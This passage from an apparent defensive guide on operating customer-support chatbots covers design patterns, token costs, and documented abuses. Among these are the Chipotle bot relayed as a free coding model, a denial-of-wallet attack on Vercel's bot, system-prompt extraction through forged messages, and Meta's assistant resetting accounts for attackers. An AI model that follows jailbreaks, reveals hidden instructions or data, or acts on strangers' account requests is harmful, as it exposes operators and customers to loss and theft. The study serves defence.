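All of these methods try to control text that the model is free to write. An operator can instead have the model read the customer's message and only pick from a list of actions the operator wrote in advance, such as linking to the last order or opening the page for changing a password. Ordinary software then carries out the action, and the output never goes back to the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern.

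Copperwick could give the model 40 numbered replies and actions and accept only a number in return. If the model wrote anything else, the server would send the fallback reply. A user could still jailbreak the model, but could only make it pick one of the 40 options, such as the reply with the returns policy. Users couldn't get the bot to write code for them, because no text that the model writes would reach them. The model would also use only a few output tokens per message.

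One of the paper's ten case studies is a furniture retailer's support bot. It answers questions on topics such as opening hours, dimensions and assembly, and can file returns, schedule installations and cancel orders. Since the retailer controls the documents the bot reads, the paper considers customers' messages the main risk. One harm is a "screenshot attack", in which a user gets the bot to say something silly or disparaging and posts it, as Ashley Beauchamp did to DPD. The paper concludes that keeping the bot on the subject of furniture is the largest problem in this application.

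It compares three designs. The first is the yes-or-no topic classifier that a mixed question can fool. The second keeps a list of requests that an honest customer might make. Software converts each message into numbers that represent its meaning, finds the closest request on the list, and runs it if it is near enough. A user may be able to craft a message that matches the wrong request, but every request on the list is safe to run. The system refuses any request the developers didn't think of, even a reasonable one.

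The third design helps when the model still has to write something, such as a summary of search results. The model first turns the customer's message into a structured request, such as a database query. The software then deletes the message, and the model writes its summary from the request and the results alone. A customer who slips a demand for a large discount into a question about a car gets an ordinary list of offers, because the model can't see the demand when it writes the list. This works only if the structured request has no room for free text, since a query with a "notes" field would carry the demand through.

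These designs fail by being unhelpful. The model may pick the wrong reply, and a customer who asks about a nickel allergy and gets instructions for cleaning steel is worse off than one who gets "I don't know". A fixed list also can't compare two pans for someone who cooks on induction and has a weak wrist, which is the sort of question that makes a language model useful.

### Choosing for a small shop and for a bank

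For a shop like Copperwick, an off-domain reply costs a few cents and may cause some embarrassment, while a wrong refusal can lose a sale. The shop should use fixed actions where they don't make the service worse for customers. Tools and prepared text can handle order tracking, returns and price totals, and the model should write freely only about choosing and caring for products. The shop should then test a reminder on a few dozen genuine questions, in every language its customers use, and drop it if the bot answers noticeably fewer of them.

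I would first have the company run a classifier in the background, recording flags without blocking messages. This loses no customers and shows how much abuse there is. Blocking becomes worthwhile if off-domain messages are nearer 10% than 1% of the total, or if most of them are spam of the kind the protein help desk receives. Training and certification are excessive for this problem.

At a bank, a reply about the wrong product may break rules on financial advice, and staff can handle the messages that the bot refuses. Anything that touches an account should go through fixed actions, and answers on regulated subjects should be text that the bank's lawyers have approved. The bot can still write freely when explaining how things work, but both the request and the answer should go through checks that work in different ways, and the session should end after several flags.

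JPMorgan's results suggest that such a check will often be wrong, so a flagged message should go to a person instead of being refused. At the rates in Copperwick's example, staff would receive 2,930 of every 100,000 messages, which is about 98 hours of work at two minutes each. The support agent in *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) takes a similar approach. It combines Amazon's general content filters with its own blocks on requests for unauthorised products and questions about internal processes, and its developers test the input filters on thousands of attacks and harmless messages. A separate part of the system passes customers who seem vulnerable to a specialist team by phone. The agent also blocks every message that isn't in English, which prevents attackers from disguising requests in other languages but leaves some customers without help from the bot.

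A bank that runs its own model could add a probe, which did well on unfamiliar requests and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Certification makes sense only for a narrow service with a large archive of past answers. The bank must also want a limit on particular forbidden texts and accept that it may lose one good answer in seven.

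## Limiting the cost of unauthorised use

Copperwick loses about three cents when a visitor gets its bot to write one long program. If someone connected the bot to a few hundred programmers' coding tools, the shop could lose thousands of dollars before anyone looked at the bill.

Visitors who want off-domain help have to jailbreak the bot, type by hand, and stop once they have an answer. A relay is software that makes the bot look like an ordinary model service to other programs. It usually depends on a jailbreak too, but it can pass on many people's requests all day, and its owner can charge them for it. Other attackers want only to run up the operator's bill, which CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) calls a "denial of wallet" attack. They don't need a jailbreak because they have no use for the bot's answers. *Let's burn some Tokens!*, an undated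 post on a personal blog, argues that they can pass for very thorough customers by asking only plausible customer questions. Domain restrictions and topic classifiers don't stop this because the questions are on topic.

### What a conversation costs

The operator pays for the model to reread the whole conversation on every turn. Suppose a conversation has *n* turns, and on each turn the server sends a system prompt of *S* tokens and retrieved passages of *R* tokens. Each customer message is *u* tokens long and each answer is *a*. On turn *k* the model reads the system prompt, the passages, *k* customer messages and the *k* − 1 answers it has already given. Over the whole conversation, this adds up to

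> input tokens = *n*(*S* + *R*) + *u* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The model also writes *n* × *a* output tokens. The operator pays the input price for the tokens the model reads and the output price for those it writes. The number of input tokens from messages and answers grows roughly with the square of *n*, so a conversation that runs twice as long can cost almost four times as much.

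An ordinary five-turn chat at Copperwick, with a 1,000-token system prompt, 3,000 tokens of retrieved passages, 50-token messages and 200-token answers, uses 22,750 input tokens (5 × 4,000 + 50 × 15 + 200 × 10) and 1,000 output tokens. If a programmer uses the same bot for 20 turns, with 500-token messages and 3,000-token answers, the chat uses 755,000 input tokens (20 × 4,000 + 500 × 210 + 3,000 × 190) and 60,000 output tokens.

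The table shows what each costs at the autumn 2026 prices in Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, using the price quoted earlier for Terra.

| Models | Input / output price per million tokens | Ordinary chat | Coding session |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.3 cents | 11 cents |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $1 / $5 | 2.8 cents | $1.06 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 5.6 cents | $2.11 |
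| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 22 cents | $8.44 |

The coding session costs 38 times as much as the chat. This ratio is the same on every row because output costs five times as much as input for all these models. Three-quarters of the coding session's input is the bot's earlier answers.

Caching reduces the cost of rereading text. With both GPT-6.2 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, storing text costs $2.50 per million tokens and reading it back costs $0.10 per million. If the server caches everything except the retrieved passages, which change each turn, the cost of the coding session falls from $2.11 to about 95 cents and that of the ordinary chat from 5.6 cents to 4.6. The saving is larger for the coding session because it contains more repetition.

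Other choices raise the cost. Some software leaves old retrieved passages in the conversation, so the model rereads those too, which brings the ordinary chat to 11.6 cents without caching. Both companies charge a cent for each web search on top of the tokens. Models that reason before they answer cost more than the figures in the table, because providers bill the reasoning as output.

Nik Kale, a member of the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, told CIO that a normal support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a small coding request more than 2,000, which makes the coding request about ten times as expensive. This comparison seems to leave out the system prompt and the retrieved passages, which cost the same either way. With those included, a 200-token answer on GPT-6.2 Sol costs one cent and a 2,000-token answer costs 2.8 cents, so large multiples come from visitors who keep sending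 requests.

The analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia told the magazine that if 5–8% of traffic is off-purpose or unusually complex, it can account for a quarter or more of the spending. The arithmetic is sound, since if 5% of Copperwick's conversations were like the coding session, they would account for two-thirds of its bill. But the 5% is an assumption, and nobody seems to have published a measurement. If Copperwick has 20,000 chats a month on GPT-6.2 Sol, it pays $1,110. Turning 1% of them into coding sessions adds about $410, or about $20 on the cheapest models. A small shop would notice an extra $410, but probably not an extra $20.

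### The Chipotle relay

In March 2026, posts spread online claiming that Pepper, Chipotle's support bot, would write Python. Chipotle spokesperson Sally Evans told CIO in April that the viral post was a doctored image and that "Pepper neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code". She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or why Chipotle thought the image was fake. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* repeated the denial that month, along with doubts about similar screenshots of a McDonald's bot.

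By June, according to Wright's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* (2026), a developer named Maksim Soltan had built software that let other programs use Pepper, Chipotle's chatbot, as a language model. Rob Dezendorf, a "creative technologist" in Brooklyn, then connected Pepper to an open-source coding tool and published the result as Chipotlai Max. Vercel also described the project as turning Chipotle's bot into a model service. Wright reports that Chipotle quickly changed Pepper so that nobody could use it this way again.

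Evans may have been right about the image, since people can fake a screenshot of something that really happens. But a bot without generative AI couldn't have run a coding tool, so either that part of the denial was wrong or the relay never worked. The relay probably worked, because otherwise Chipotle would have had nothing to close. This conclusion relies heavily on Wright's article, which does not quote the company on the change, and neither Wright nor Vercel describes testing the relay.

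Pepper was launched in 2020 on Amelia, a conversation system from the software company IPSoft. Wright does not explain how Pepper came to write Python. Perhaps somebody later connected a language model to it without announcing the change. An operator that buys its bot should ask the supplier which model answers customers and who pays when use rises.

Evidence of this weakness goes beyond the Chipotle case. Social media posts showed Amazon's customer-service bot writing code for the Fibonacci sequence and giving a recipe for spaghetti bolognese, and CIO's staff got similar results themselves.

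### The attack on Vercel's documentation bot

Vercel runs a chatbot on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer questions about its documentation. On 12 April 2026, traffic to the chatbot rose to about ten times the normal volume and peaked at 1,300 requests a minute. The requests came through residential proxies, which hide the source of traffic by routing it through home internet connections. Vercel says this volume would have cost more than $10,000 a day.

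At 1,300 requests a minute, or 1.87 million a day, each request cost about half a cent. Anthropic charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens for Haiku 4.5, so half a cent buys roughly 4,000 tokens of input and a few hundred of output. That is the size of a normal answer from a documentation bot, so the attacker was apparently sending many modest requests rather than a few very large ones.

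The $10,000 figure is a projection of the busiest minute over a full day, not Vercel's actual loss. It includes normal traffic, which would cost about $1,000 a day at the same rate. Vercel counted "hundreds of thousands" of bot requests over two days. Half a million would have cost about $2,700 if the chatbot had answered them all, but Vercel blocked many before they reached the model.

Vercel opens its article by comparing a web request that costs a fraction of a cent with a single prompt that can cost $2, and calls AI a million times more expensive. Requests to its own bot cost only a few thousand times as much as a web request, but that gap is still big enough to explain why defences built for ordinary web traffic may not be enough. Vercel has a reason to stress the danger, because it sells BotID, the remedy it recommends.

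### How many relays use support bots

The best evidence on relays in general is Hou and colleagues' collection of 513 projects. The number created each month rose from 41 in July 2026 to 91 in September, then fell to 84 in October. The projects draw on 64 services, of which only Chipotle's Pepper is clearly a company's support bot. Another, uhelp.ai, is hard to classify because the study gives little more than its name. Almost all the rest are public chat sites and coding assistants.

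Most of the projects probably carry little traffic. The median project has a single star on GitHub, the site where developers publish code, and ten projects have 89% of the stars. Hou and colleagues followed 199 projects for three months after the month they were created, and more than half received no changes in that time.

Chipotlai Max's page asked for help doing the same to Home Depot, Lowe's, Target and Starbucks, according to Vercel. None of those companies appears among the 64 services in November. A support bot is a poor choice for people who want free model use, because they can get it from DeepSeek's or Google's own chat sites without a jailbreak. Justin St-Maurice, a technical counsellor at Info-Tech Research Group, made the same argument to CIO, calling a company's chatbot "probably the worst tool for this". Kale disagreed because free chat services limit usage and many support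 bots don't.

The study can't show how much companies lose through support bots. It covers only published code, so it misses resellers who keep theirs private, and it excludes attacks meant only to run up a bill. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) summarises Matt Lenhard's account of how fraudsters sell model use at about a tenth of the normal price. Their sources include poorly built support chatbots, free credits on new accounts and stolen cards, but Hackaday gives no figure for how much each one supplies.

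### Legal remedies in the United States

Chipotle had not sued Dezendorf by June 2026. Some people online suggested that Chipotlai Max broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the 1986 federal law against unauthorised access to computers. Joseph DeMarco, a cybercrime lawyer, told Wright that there was "no hacking involved" and "no password-guessing", since anyone can use the bot for free. He compared it to taking too many free samples at a Costco.

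This reasoning depends on the bot being open to everyone. It might not apply to someone who bypasses a sign-in page or keeps using a relay after the operator has blocked it.

Chipotle has a more direct claim under its terms of use, which forbid users to alter its services except as needed for their intended purpose. Hou and colleagues also record a ban on providing the service to others. Yafit Lev-Aritz, who teaches law at Baruch College, told Wright that sending Pepper's answers to a coding tool has nothing to do with customer support, but that damages would be hard to quantify when the bot is public and its costs barely change. An operator that logs tokens for each session could estimate its loss, though the amount may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

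Lev-Aritz saw more legal risk in how Dezendorf promoted the project. The page included instructions for doing the same to other companies' bots, which could help prove intent in a case under the 1986 Act and gives more companies a reason to sue. Dezendorf told Wright that the project was "definitely not legal", a stricter view than either expert took.

These are two opinions about one American case, and no court has ruled on it. An operator should still forbid automated access, resale and off-purpose use in its terms, since this costs almost nothing. The ban gives the operator a clear reason to close an account or complain to the site that hosts a relay's code, although complaints may achieve little. Hou and colleagues reported all 513 projects to GitHub but had seen a warning from GitHub on only two of them.

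### Capping answers, messages and sessions

An operator can usually set a maximum length for each answer, but used alone, this limit can increase the cost of misuse. Suppose Copperwick limits answers to 500 tokens but does not limit the length of conversations. The programmer who wanted 60,000 tokens of code can still get them in 120 turns by telling the bot to continue. If each of those messages is 50 tokens long, the model processes about 4.4 million input tokens, and the session costs $9.43 instead of $2.11. With caching, it costs about $1.90 instead of 95 cents. Many visitors would give up long before turn 120, but a script would keep sending messages.

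The cap therefore needs a limit on turns too. If Copperwick allows ten turns, 500-token answers and 300-token customer messages, a session costs at most about 21 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, or one cent on GPT-6 Luna, excluding charges for tools and reasoning. The message limit is easy to forget because input is cheap, but without it a visitor could paste a 20,000-token document into the first message, and the model would process it on all ten turns, adding 40 cents on Sol.

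The server has to enforce these limits, and if it also keeps the conversation record, it can easily count turns and tokens. The server, not the browser, should also set the model and the maximum length of the answer. Vercel considers AI "playgrounds", where a visitor controls both the prompt and the model, the most exposed kind of service, and support bots with a fixed system prompt on the server less exposed.

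Caps inconvenience some real customers. Someone comparing six pans may need more than 500 tokens, and an answer that stops mid-sentence looks broken. The system prompt should set a target length well below the cap, so that the bot rarely reaches it. A customer who still needs help at the tenth turn probably needs a person, so the bot can then offer a form for contacting staff, as *Let's burn some Tokens!* also suggests.

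No cap on a session limits how many sessions someone opens. Ten thousand sessions at 21 cents each still cost $2,100.

### Daily budgets

Of these controls, only a daily budget limits total spending. Copperwick's 20,000 monthly chats normally cost about $37 a day. If the server stops calling the model once the day's spending reaches $110, Copperwick can spend at most about $3,300 a month, regardless of who misuses the chatbot or how skilled they are.

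However, an attacker can use up the budget on purpose. At 21 cents a session, about 350 sessions would be enough on an ordinary day, and a script can open that many in minutes. Copperwick's customers would then have no access to the bot until midnight. Kaya and colleagues found bots on live sites that had stopped responding after using up their OpenAI quota, though perhaps through ordinary use.

Copperwick can reduce the effect of the outage by reserving part of the budget for visitors who give a valid order number. When the rest runs out, the server can offer anonymous visitors prepared replies and a contact form, which use no tokens. Copperwick should also check whether its provider's spending limit stops requests or only sends a warning email, and keep its own count if necessary.

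A budget doesn't catch slow losses. Gogia told CIO that off-purpose use shows up as a gradual drift in the cost of a session, not a spike, so it seldom sets off an alarm. Copperwick can monitor the average cost of a conversation. If 1% of its chats became coding sessions, the average would rise from 5.6 cents to 7.6. An alert set at seven cents would catch that, but a daily budget of $110 would not. A change of model, a longer system prompt or a new tool would also set off the alert, so someone has to check the most expensive sessions before concluding that the chatbot is being misused.

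### Limits by address and by account

Many sites limit how many requests can come from one internet address. This works against a single visitor with a simple script. In the attack on Vercel, the residential proxies spread the requests across so many addresses that no single address sent enough to trigger a limit. Even if Vercel had allowed each address only one request a minute, an attacker with 1,300 addresses could have kept up the full rate, and Vercel says attackers acquire addresses by the thousand. A stricter limit can hurt customers, because everyone in an office or on a mobile network may share an address.

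Token limits work better than request limits, because one long coding answer can cost more than answering a dozen questions about delivery times. Request limits fail against proxies for the same reason.

Making visitors sign in hinders abuse only if accounts are hard to get. Hou and colleagues found that 304 of the 1,588 routes they traced, about 19%, choose or rotate between several accounts. They also cite a case at Kilo Code, an AI coding company, where attackers created thousands of accounts to collect free credits and then resold the access.

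Copperwick wants its bot to help people who have not bought anything yet, but if it requires sign-in, few of them will create an account to ask whether a pan works on an induction hob. The shop would do better to let anyone ask a few questions and give longer sessions to people with a recent order, since faking an order costs money. AI companies with more to lose have gone further. Claire Vo, who runs an AI tool for product managers, writes in *How I fight token fraud as a solo founder* (2026) that fraud through relays and several other schemes cost her company tens of thousands of dollars in a year, and that she ended free trials.

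### Checking each request for a real browser

Vercel's remedy is a check in the visitor's browser that shows no puzzle and classifies each request as human or automated before the model runs. Vercel says it blocked more than ten thousand requests in the first minutes of the April attack and that traffic was back to normal within a day.

Its case for checking every request, instead of once per visit, is that this raises the attacker's cost. If passing the check costs one cent, an attacker who passes it once and then sends 1,000 requests pays a thousandth of a cent per request, compared with a full cent if the check runs every time.

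The check can deter resellers without being unbeatable if passing it costs them more than they earn. Vercel mentions resale at 5–10% of the list price, and Hackaday gives a similar figure, so a request that costs the operator half a cent would sell for about 0.05 cents at most. Hackaday also concludes that friction in general pushes fraudsters towards easier targets. Someone who wants to hurt the operator doesn't need to make a profit and may simply pay to pass the check.

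Browser checks also miss visitors who type unrelated requests by hand, and they may miss software that controls a genuine browser. Of the routes that Hou and colleagues traced, 83% send requests directly and 14% go through a browser. About 12% already include a way to handle access challenges. These figures mostly describe chat sites, so the shares for support bots could differ. The paid version of Vercel's BotID looks for further signs of bots, such as identical browser characteristics appearing at many addresses. In one incident, it took about ten minutes to recognise a new bot network (Sabic, 2026, *How to protect your AI endpoints with Vercel BotID*).

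Neither page gives the number of real customers the check turns away or bots it lets through, and both pages come from the company that sells it. The check also blocks legitimate AI assistants unless the operator allows them by name. This could become more important to shops as customers start sending assistants to ask about orders. The guide covers sites hosted on Vercel. The basic version of the check is free, and the more thorough one needs a paid plan.

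### Cheaper models and protected keys

Using a cheaper model reduces every kind of loss. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a twentieth of the price of GPT-6.2 Sol. At Luna's prices, Vercel's $10,000 a day would have been $1,000. A cheaper model is also worth less to resellers, whose customers usually want a strong one.

Smaller models cost less to run, but *OffTopicEval* found that they often stay within their domain less reliably. Off-topic answers matter less when each costs a fraction of a cent. A smaller model may also serve customers worse, and the operator has to test that separately.

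Some operators send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. A programming task looks hard, so such a system could send a freeloader's work to the most expensive model. The software should check whether a request belongs to the domain before judging its difficulty. Long sessions can also reduce the saving from using a small model. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for any request whose prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and a session like the programmer's would pass that point on its 29th turn.

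All these limits work only if visitors' requests pass through the operator's server on their way to the provider. If the API key is in the web page's code, anyone who finds it can call the provider directly, without the system prompt, the caps or the browser check. They may also be able to choose the most expensive model on the account. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna, so if a bot that uses Luna exposes its key, the bill could be far higher than the bot's normal use would produce.

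Copperwick should keep the chatbot's API key on the server. It should use a separate key for the bot, so that replacing it after a leak doesn't interrupt anything else. That key should have its own spending limit and, if the provider allows it, access to only one model. Hiding the key isn't enough if the server accepts requests from anyone. A shop plugin in INCIBE's database had this flaw, which let outsiders send requests billed to the owner.

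### How much protection is worth paying for

*This problem might not need a solution* (2026) suggests that the best response may be to ignore freeloaders and concentrate on serving customers. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO that most large organisations either pay a flat rate for their models or run them internally, so extra use is unlikely to cost them much. This argument is good for visitors who want an occasional script but weak for automated use of a bot billed by the token. Vo's losses, at a company whose product is AI, show that determined resellers will spend a year working on one small target if it pays.

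Copperwick should start with the caps, the daily budget, the separate key and the cost alert. They need little more than a few days of a developer's time, and they limit the loss even if every other defence fails. A cheaper model is worth testing at the same time. The shop can put off browser checks and sign-in until its logs show automated traffic, as long as someone reads the alerts, because an attack like the one on Vercel would use up a $110 budget in about 15 minutes.

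## Limiting what the bot can reveal or change

A spending limit does not protect information, because one short reply can reveal another customer's address. The damage from a leak depends on what the bot reveals. A leaked system prompt mainly harms the operator. Leaked retrieval documents can also expose the operator's staff and suppliers, and leaked customer records expose people who may not know that the company has a chatbot.

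An operator can plan for all of these by assuming that a visitor can eventually obtain anything the model can read while answering them. One reason is that a model can fail to follow an instruction to keep something private, as Kariyappa and Suh found when a model decided to withhold an access code and then printed it.

Repeated attempts make a leak more likely. If one message in 200 extracts a secret, a script that sends 500 different messages has about a 92% chance of getting it (1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, and some models have withheld their instructions in every test of a particular kind, so this calculation overstates the risk for some bots. But an operator can't tell in advance which ones, and keeping a secret out of the model's reach usually takes little effort.

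### How easily bots give up their system prompts

Kaya and colleagues sent the bots on 300 live sites an ordinary message asking for the system prompt, and only 1% complied. Forged system messages, which the plugin accepted at the time, raised this to 56%, and forged assistant messages raised it to 55%. Some bots revealed their prompts in response to only one of the two forgeries, so together the forgeries produced the 219 prompts discussed earlier, from 73% of the sites.

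The researchers could not compare these prompts with the originals. They counted a reply as a leak if at least three of its sentences read like a system prompt, so they would also have counted a plausible prompt that the bot had invented. Invented prompts can't explain much of the result, though, because three-quarters of the replies closely matched known templates.

In the simulated water-bottle shop, the researchers knew the real prompts and searched the replies for excerpts from them. The table shows how often the attack succeeded. The rows for all 11 models cover 110 runs per prompt, and the row for OpenAI's models covers 50 runs per prompt.

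| Role of the attacker's message | Models | Loose prompt | General prompt | Specific prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (ordinary message) | All 11 | 28% | 0% | 1% |
| Assistant (forged) | All 11 | 41% | 38% | 42% |
| System (forged) | 5 OpenAI | 54% | 60% | 60% |

The stricter prompts, which warn the bot not to reveal data, stopped almost every ordinary message. Under the loose prompt, 25 of the 31 successes came from Google's three models and the other six from GPT-4.1 mini. Stricter wording made no difference against forged messages, although it had helped considerably when the researchers forged messages to get code. An operator whose plugin accepts forged messages therefore can't protect the bot's prompt by rewording it. The choice of model mattered more. Anthropic's three models never disclosed either of the stricter prompts, even to forged assistant messages.

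Four of the 17 plugins exposed the system prompt in plain text, so reading it required no attack. About 1,200 sites used those four in April 2025. Roughly half of these sites were on one plugin, whose vendor fixed the problem promptly after Kaya and colleagues reported it. In their earlier poster, Landerer and colleagues describe three plugins that included the system prompt in requests from the visitor's browser, where anyone can read it with developer tools.

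### Whether a system prompt is a secret

According to OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a security group's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, developers should not treat the prompt as a secret or rely on it as a security control. If a leaked prompt does serious damage, the real fault is a developer's mistake, such as putting a password in the prompt or leaving the model to enforce a rule that software should enforce. Users can also work out most of a bot's rules by watching what it refuses, as dusoft did with Bright Data's bot.

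SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* gives the example of a support bot whose prompt contains the code for a premium customer tier. An attacker who extracts the code can pose as a premium customer and get better service. This works only because the system relies on what customers say about their tier, and it would fail if the server looked up the tier in the customer's account.

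OWASP's 2026 list widens the entry to cover everything the model reads that the user doesn't see, including retrieved text and tool descriptions. It advises developers to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable", according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). This exposure ranks eighth, and disclosure of sensitive information ranks second. A practitioner vote accounts for three-quarters of the ranking, and 7,714 recorded incidents account for the rest. Invicti reports that disclosure of sensitive information was the only entry on which the vote and the incident data fully matched.

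OWASP is right about passwords and permissions, but its argument doesn't cover information that does harm just by being known. Suppose Copperwick's prompt lets the bot offer 15% off to customers who threaten to buy elsewhere. Once somebody posts this online, many customers will make the threat, even though nobody has defeated a security control. Copperwick should keep the discount rule out of the prompt and have its server decide who qualifies. The server can then give the model an individual discount code for each customer who qualifies.

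Copperwick could publish the rest of its rule on the shop's website without much harm. A visitor who reads it learns that the bot writes gift messages of up to four lines, and might try to get it to write something else in that form. Copperwick can still tell the bot to keep its instructions private, as long as the bot tells customers what it can help with. This seems to help against ordinary messages.

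### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

A company has more to lose from leaked instructions when the bot is its product. OpenEvidence, which offers an AI tool that answers medical professionals' questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts in February 2025. Its claims included misappropriation of trade secrets, computer fraud and breach of its terms of use. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway's co-founder, Louis Mullie, had repeatedly tried to extract the tool's instructions, sometimes by hiding the request among ordinary medical questions. The complaint also accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials to get access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025).

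Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it and others can't readily find it out by proper means. Gershenson and Pope (2026) add in *Trade Secrets 2026* that courts usually protect the visible parts of a product much less than its hidden workings. A system prompt is hard to classify because it is hidden text that the chatbot can reveal in its visible replies. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details can still be a trade secret if the model freely provides them.

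In its motion to dismiss, Pathway Medical (2025) argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret and that the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not apply to public websites. It also argued that questioning a public chatbot is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. If the allegation about stolen credentials is true, it weakens the two arguments that rely on public access, because a tool that checks credentials is not open to everyone as a shop's bot is.

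No ruling settled these arguments. OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025, after Doximity, which it was also suing, bought Pathway. It kept the right to sue again and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). A third case, against Veracity Health, was settled soon afterwards. On 15 October 2026, OpenEvidence, Doximity and Pathway told the judge they had reached a settlement in principle, according to Manganis's *Medical AI Platforms Report Settlement Amid Discovery Battle* (2026). Gershenson and Pope had already written that the Pathway case left the main questions unanswered, and the settlement makes an answer from the Doximity case unlikely.

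OWASP's advice and OpenEvidence's claim are compatible in principle, because OWASP tells developers what to expect from attackers and the claim concerns whether an attacker acted unlawfully. They could conflict over "reasonable measures", because a defendant might cite OWASP to argue that a company which puts a secret in a prompt has not protected it. The company could reply that it restricted access to verified professionals and banned extraction in its terms. The operator of a public shop bot would struggle to make the first argument, and an operator who copied the vendor's template has no secret to defend.

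### Documents loaded for retrieval

In a July 2024 scan, Landerer and colleagues found three plugins that exposed, word for word, documents that site administrators had supplied on more than 250 university websites. The documents contained potentially non-public information such as email addresses. The poster does not describe how sensitive the rest of the information was or whether anyone misused it.

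Kaya and colleagues also came across live bots that, in conversation, disclosed email addresses and past exchanges between customers and support staff, though they don't report how many bots did so. The plugins' crawlers collect all the visible text on a site, which can include support questions that customers posted publicly, and operators also upload files. None of the 17 plugins has a built-in tool for removing personal details, so site owners have to remove them themselves and may not know they need to.

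According to Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10*, retrieval has no built-in check on who may see an indexed document, so one question can return both a public help page and a confidential personnel record.

The length of the passages, roughly 450 words each in the water-bottle simulation, adds to the problem. A question about the price of a pan may need one line of text, but the model receives the whole passage. If Copperwick uploads a supplier's price list so that the bot can quote retail prices, the same passage may contain the wholesale prices. A visitor can then ask what the shop pays for its pans, and the figure stays private only if the model follows instructions to withhold it.

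Copperwick should give a public bot only documents it would be willing to publish. This rules out some useful material, such as the staff handbook and old support emails, which often contain the best answers to unusual questions. Someone can rewrite those answers without names or internal figures, which takes time but also removes outdated advice.

Some operators need to give different customers different information. If Copperwick has a confidential price list for cafés and restaurants, the server should label those passages and search them only when the visitor has signed in to a trade account. The restriction has to apply before the search ranks the passages. Otherwise, trade prices could fill all the top places, and removing them afterward would leave the model with no passages to answer an ordinary visitor from. Separate indexes for public and trade documents are simpler and harder to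 get wrong. Telling the model to ignore passages that the visitor may not see isn't enough, because a jailbreak could still get the model to reveal them.

One of the 17 plugins trains the model on the operator's content instead of retrieving passages. The server then can't limit which visitors can get that information, and the operator can't reliably remove a document without retraining the model.

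Operators may also struggle to see what text the bot has retrieved. Fifteen of the plugins collect text from the site automatically, and only two of these show the retrieved passages in their dashboards. The rest record the visitor's messages and the bot's answers, so a confidential file can reach the model many times before a reply reveals it. Reading the index is a more reliable way to find such files.

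### The Instagram account takeovers

Customers' accounts need stronger protection because the bot may be able to change them as well as read them. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was giving all Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could handle password resets. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reports that Meta presented the assistant partly as a defence against account theft.

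By the end of May, attackers were using the assistant to steal accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video that pro-Iran hackers posted on Telegram. In the video, the attacker appeared to be connecting from near the account owner's home town, requested a password reset and opened a chat with the assistant. The attacker then told it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which the attacker used to reset the password.

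The stolen accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Thieves also took short usernames, which collectors pay for. Researchers put the combined value of two at more than $1 million, though that was probably an asking price.

The Decoder reports that Meta disabled the affected functions on 29 May. According to TechRadar's *Meta patches flaw*, the company announced that there had been "no breach of our systems". About a week later, Meta filed a data breach notice in Maine. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users on 12 June, gives the dates of the incident as 17 April to 31 May. The Decoder cites an outside account that traces the method to late March. An intruder could have read private messages, contact details and dates of birth, and entered linked Facebook and Threads accounts.

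*Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, says Meta notified at least 20,225 people that intruders had compromised their accounts. SecurityWeek says the accounts "may have been hacked", and Meta told users only that the bug may have let someone in, so the figure is best read as the number of people Meta warned. The Decoder reported early on that the attack got round two-factor authentication, but later coverage says the flaw affected only accounts that didn't have it switched on.

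The Decoder calls the attack a prompt injection, because a language model can't reliably tell a malicious request from a harmless one. In its filing, Meta instead blamed a bug in a separate code path that kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account, and wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". The Decoder's explanation suggests training the model better, while Meta's suggests fixing the code.

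Published descriptions of the main method fit Meta's explanation better. The attackers asked an account recovery service to recover an account, so they didn't need to disguise the request or give the assistant a new role. Neither a domain restriction nor a topic classifier would have stopped them, because every message was on-topic. Even if Meta's explanation is right, the design was still poor, because the assistant gave strangers a way to reach the faulty code. A single test with an address that wasn't on the account would have exposed the bug.

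Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program with more authority than its user uses that authority on the user's behalf. Attackers can exploit any such program, whether it runs on a language model or an ordinary web form. The Decoder also mentions an unconfirmed second method, in which attackers reportedly got Meta's AI to enter a supposed development mode. This sounds much more like a jailbreak, but checking the email address would have stopped it too.

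### Checking permission in ordinary code

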